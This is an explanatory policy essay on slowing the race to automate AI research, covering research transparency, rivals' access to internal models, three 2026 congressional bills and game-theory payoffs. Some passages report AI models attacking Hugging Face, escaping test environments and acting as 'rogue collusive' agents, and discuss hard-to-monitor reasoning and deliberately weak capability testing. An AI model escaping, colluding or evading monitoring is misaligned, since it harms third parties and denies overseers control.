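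The plan separates inference data centres, which run finished models for customers, from research data centres, which train new ones. Each research centre has a database of weights and other secrets that no human may view. A separate database holds the code, the prompts and the reasoning that AI agents write down, and anybody may request material from it. Outsiders could also rent computing power inside the centre to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

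A limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would help keep a model's weights inside, while letting ideas out far more easily. People would bid for this capacity, and a copy of everything that left would go into a free public database. At that rate, 86 gigabytes could leave each day, enough for millions of pages of text. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thief would need 23 days to copy it out, even if they outbid everyone else for all the capacity.

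The AI Futures Project thinks this would remove much of the reason to race, because a company's main advantage over its rivals is its better algorithms. If everyone gets a discovery at once, the company that made it gains little. In Gan's model, three companies chose a slower pace for the same reason once each published its findings immediately.

Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people monitor them. The plan gives the example of a model that reasons in strings of numbers, which might be more capable but much harder to monitor. Each company has a reason to research such models in case a rival develops one first. Under total research transparency, every company could see that nobody else was trying, and a company that did try would have to share the result. If only government auditors could see the research, the company would keep the advantage to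 itself, so it would have a reason to start the work and then to persuade the auditors that it was safer than it looked.

The group compares three designs and makes a very rough guess at how much of the research would leak from each:

| Design | What leaves the research centres | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Finished models and most research, on request | 67% |
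| Filtered transparency | Finished models, auditors' redacted reports, and researchers who go home with what they remember | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, while researchers and auditors stay on site | 14% |

The AI Futures Project counts these leaks as a drawback, since a secret project could use the algorithms. But leaks to rivals also reduce the incentive to race for a discovery. Suppose a risky research project costs a company 12 and would earn it 30 if the results stayed private, with earnings falling in proportion to the share that leaks. The company would gain about 14 under algorithmic security and 4 under filtered transparency, but lose 2 under total research transparency. Moderate openness would therefore make the project less attractive but still profitable. A project that cost only 8 would be profitable under all three designs.

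The remaining third matters for the same reason. The group expects some progress to come from large improvements in datasets, which companies could keep to themselves, so they might race for better data instead of better algorithms. In addition to openness, *AI 2040* tries to prevent this by having the American and Chinese governments directly limit the pace of research and monitor each other's data centres.

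The plan's greatest weakness is this dependence on an agreement between China and the United States. If only one country published its research, it would give its rivals its methods and receive none of theirs. The plan's main protection against secret projects is to slow the discovery of new algorithms, which also requires the agreement. The AI Futures Project concedes that leading companies and much of the American executive branch would probably oppose the plan, and that companies might avoid safety research if they had to publish embarrassing results.

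The group's main reason for the proposal is to let independent experts check the safety arguments, which matters more to it than ending the race. Without those experts, officials would depend on employees of the companies they regulate. Independent checks would help even if rivals didn't change their behaviour, and a country could get part of that benefit without an agreement by giving more outsiders access.

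### Letting rivals use a company's internal models

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, could begin with a domestic law. A developer that started using a model internally would then have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research, where an early lead might otherwise grow.

Suppose Alder has the best coding model and Birch has the best scientific data. Today, Alder can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake Birch in science. If Birch could use the same coding model, it could combine the model with its better data and stay ahead. Alder would have paid for a tool that helped its rival as much as itself. Next time, it might spend less on coding and wait for somebody else to build the tool.

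Developers guard this kind of advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before GPT-5 launched.

The proposal also requires less judgement from officials than a safety standard does, because they would only have to decide whether rivals had proper access to a model, not whether it was safe. Safety researchers at other companies could look for problems too. They might have found some in the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

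However, access would speed up companies that are behind. If internal models double Alder's research output but raise Birch's by only 30 percent, the two together produce as much research as 3.3 unassisted companies. Once Birch can use Alder's model, they produce as much as four, an increase of 21 percent. The industry would slow down only if developers later cut investment enough to outweigh this increase. A larger group of companies at the frontier would also find it harder to agree on a slowdown.

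Investment might not fall much, because coding models bring in a lot of revenue. A developer with no research advantage to gain would still want to build and sell the best one.

The law would also weaken security, because thieves and spies could reach a model through more companies, and rivals could distil it by collecting its answers. If the law covered only American companies, Chinese developers could continue to automate their research in private. An agreement to extend it to China would be easier to check than most agreements, because each side would only need to confirm that it had the same access as the other's researchers.

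That is still difficult to confirm. A developer could give rivals a weakened version, or charge so much that they rarely used it. To catch this, officials would have to inspect the company from inside and compare what rivals received with what the developer's own staff used. Rivals might also be reluctant to use the model, since their questions could show the developer what they were working on.

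### Three bills before Congress

Binding rules don't depend on rivals sharing anything. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

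| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model |
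| Limits on the growth of capability | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator can require them |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. A licensing law would give developers a known procedure instead of ad hoc decisions like this one.

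Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. The earlier test matters because automated AI research happens before release. At that stage, California's law relies on the company's own published framework, risk assessments and incident reports, and doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model.

The choice between private and government evaluators depends partly on capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on an earlier OpenAI blueprint that also relied on private assessors. It argues that an approval requirement has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five leading companies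 to assess, the government might work faster and more independently than a new private industry. This favours the SAFE AI Act's design, though the government would first have to recruit the evaluators.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a regime Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim against the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm to be what gives the other duties in such a system consequences. It also warns that a general principle is not enough until someone turns it into a workable standard.

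Only the SAFE AI Act acts directly on the speed of AI development. Under it, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the resources they put into new models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

A developer could get around a limit on its models' capabilities by testing them half-heartedly, so that they look weaker than they are. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed limit on it would restrain companies less every year, because better algorithms let them get more out of the same number of chips.

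Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the Act became law. If it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra two months apart, and at that rate a developer could release nine models in those 18 months. A fixed starting date might even encourage companies to finish risky projects before it arrived.

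Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. The effect on the race will depend more on what the auditors may examine, and how much of it they may publish, than on the hiring.

### How a power to block changes the game

In the Careful/Fast game, a fine has to reduce a Fast developer's payoff by 25 to make Careful the better choice whatever the rival does. Unlike a fine, a power to block releases also removes the model to which the careful developer was losing customers.

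Suppose officials block each Fast model with probability b. A blocked model earns nothing, and the other developer earns what it would have earned against a Careful rival. Against a Careful rival, Fast is then worth 70(1 − b), which drops below 50 once b is above about 29 percent. If the rival is Fast, the calculation has to include the chance that officials block the rival too:

- Fast is worth 35(1 − b²).
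- Careful is worth 10 + 40b.

Careful becomes the better choice once b, the probability that officials block a Fast developer's model, is above about 45 percent, so officials don't need to catch every case. At 45 percent, a careful developer facing a Fast rival earns 28 on average instead of 10, because the rival's model often never reaches the market.

But b is the chance that officials notice the missing tests, decide that they matter and hold back a product that customers and investors are waiting for. It might be close to zero if the regulator had too few evaluators or feared being responsible for losing the lead over China. The game would then be the same as under a transparency law.

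### Slowing down without a law

Many people inside the companies say they want a way to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

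The people who face this collective action problem are describing it themselves, which supports the view that developers understand the danger and race anyway. The statement did not commit any of them to slow down. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides' office presents as a direct response, would not do so either. It would collect information by having CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors.

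Anthropic did slow down slightly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

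Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. If longer delays worked in proportion, Anthropic would have to wait about one and a half to two and a half years to postpone those capabilities by six weeks, and it would probably lose its place among the leaders long before then.

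The effect is likely to be small when only one company waits, because its rivals continue their work and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research. The delay may still be useful as a signal. In a repeated game, visible restraint gives rivals a chance to reciprocate, and Altman had matched Amodei's earlier promise on outside evaluators within a day. However, a six-week delay is a much larger sacrifice than that promise, and a rival that matched it would have to trust Anthropic not to resume early.

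### Whether disclosure led to the federal bills

Defenders of transparency laws can accept most of this. They argue that stronger rules need evidence and experienced institutions, and that disclosure provides both. The 2026 federal proposals are the best available test of this argument, because they became much stronger within six months.

The state laws clearly influenced the wording of the federal bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on 4 June, followed SB 53 less closely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million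 and left out the single-incident requirement. It also did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, which would have closed one of SB 53's largest gaps.

State laws also gave AI companies a reason to support a federal law with new national duties, because it could override the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft, which combined such duties with a three-year override.

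The evidence that moved legislators came mostly from sources other than transparency laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Anthropic had published information about its models' dangerous capabilities long before any state required it, so SB 53 had little to do with the announcement.

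*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that two days later members of the House introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, justified it by citing the attack, Mythos, and an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed way to shut models down.

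The incident can't explain everything that happened that week. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the shutdown bill, but they had developed it as part of the June draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks between the draft and the bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the July bill already let a federal official suspend a model's development or deployment.

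In September, Senate negotiators were reportedly drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, Schiff cited both warnings from experts and executives and the loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents", and called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

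The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave similar reasons in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs on models that "break out of test environments" and Beyer on recent incidents and expert warnings. Neither legislator cites a report that a transparency law required. Jacobs instead objects that companies write their own rules and says that safety should never depend "on a company's promise". SB 53 relies heavily on such promises, so part of its contribution may have been to show legislators how little they guarantee.

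Support for strong rules also predates the transparency laws. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. That support faded when politics changed, and Congress took up licensing again after Mythos and the escaped agents. Events seem to have affected support for strong rules more than the growing number of safety frameworks did.

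The argument about institutions is more convincing, but their effects are still to come. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both depend on independent verification organisations, and Illinois's audits should give such organisations customers and experience. But New York's AI office doesn't begin overseeing developers until January 2027, and Illinois's audit duty starts a year later, so experience with them could not have shaped the 2026 bills. Both could still help carry out a federal law. If the SAFE AI Act passed in March 2027, its main duties would begin eight months after Illinois's audit duty, and CAISI could hire people who had worked on those audits.

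### Whether a weak law takes the place of a strong one

The first-step argument depends on legislators taking another step. After passing a modest law, they might decide that they have dealt with the problem. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that state legislators had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California passed SB 53, its disclosure law, after that stronger bill had failed. Without the compromise, the state might have passed no law at all, so it's hard to say that SB 53 took the place of something better.

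The worry is stronger in Congress, where time is scarce. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by mid-September none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. If Congress passed a weak bill, its leaders might not schedule a vote on another for years.

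This worry became public in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation at a time when legislators were unusually willing to act. He adds that it would arguably have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Other safety advocates were also angry, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft. The criticism shows that a weak proposal can also provoke demands for a better one, at least while enough people are paying attention.

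Preemption turns this risk into a legal certainty. A federal law that overrides state laws can replace stronger rules on the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 leaves New York and Congress free to demand more. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance unless Congress changed it. The override in the July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower, covering new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

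None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards. The change may reduce political support. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.
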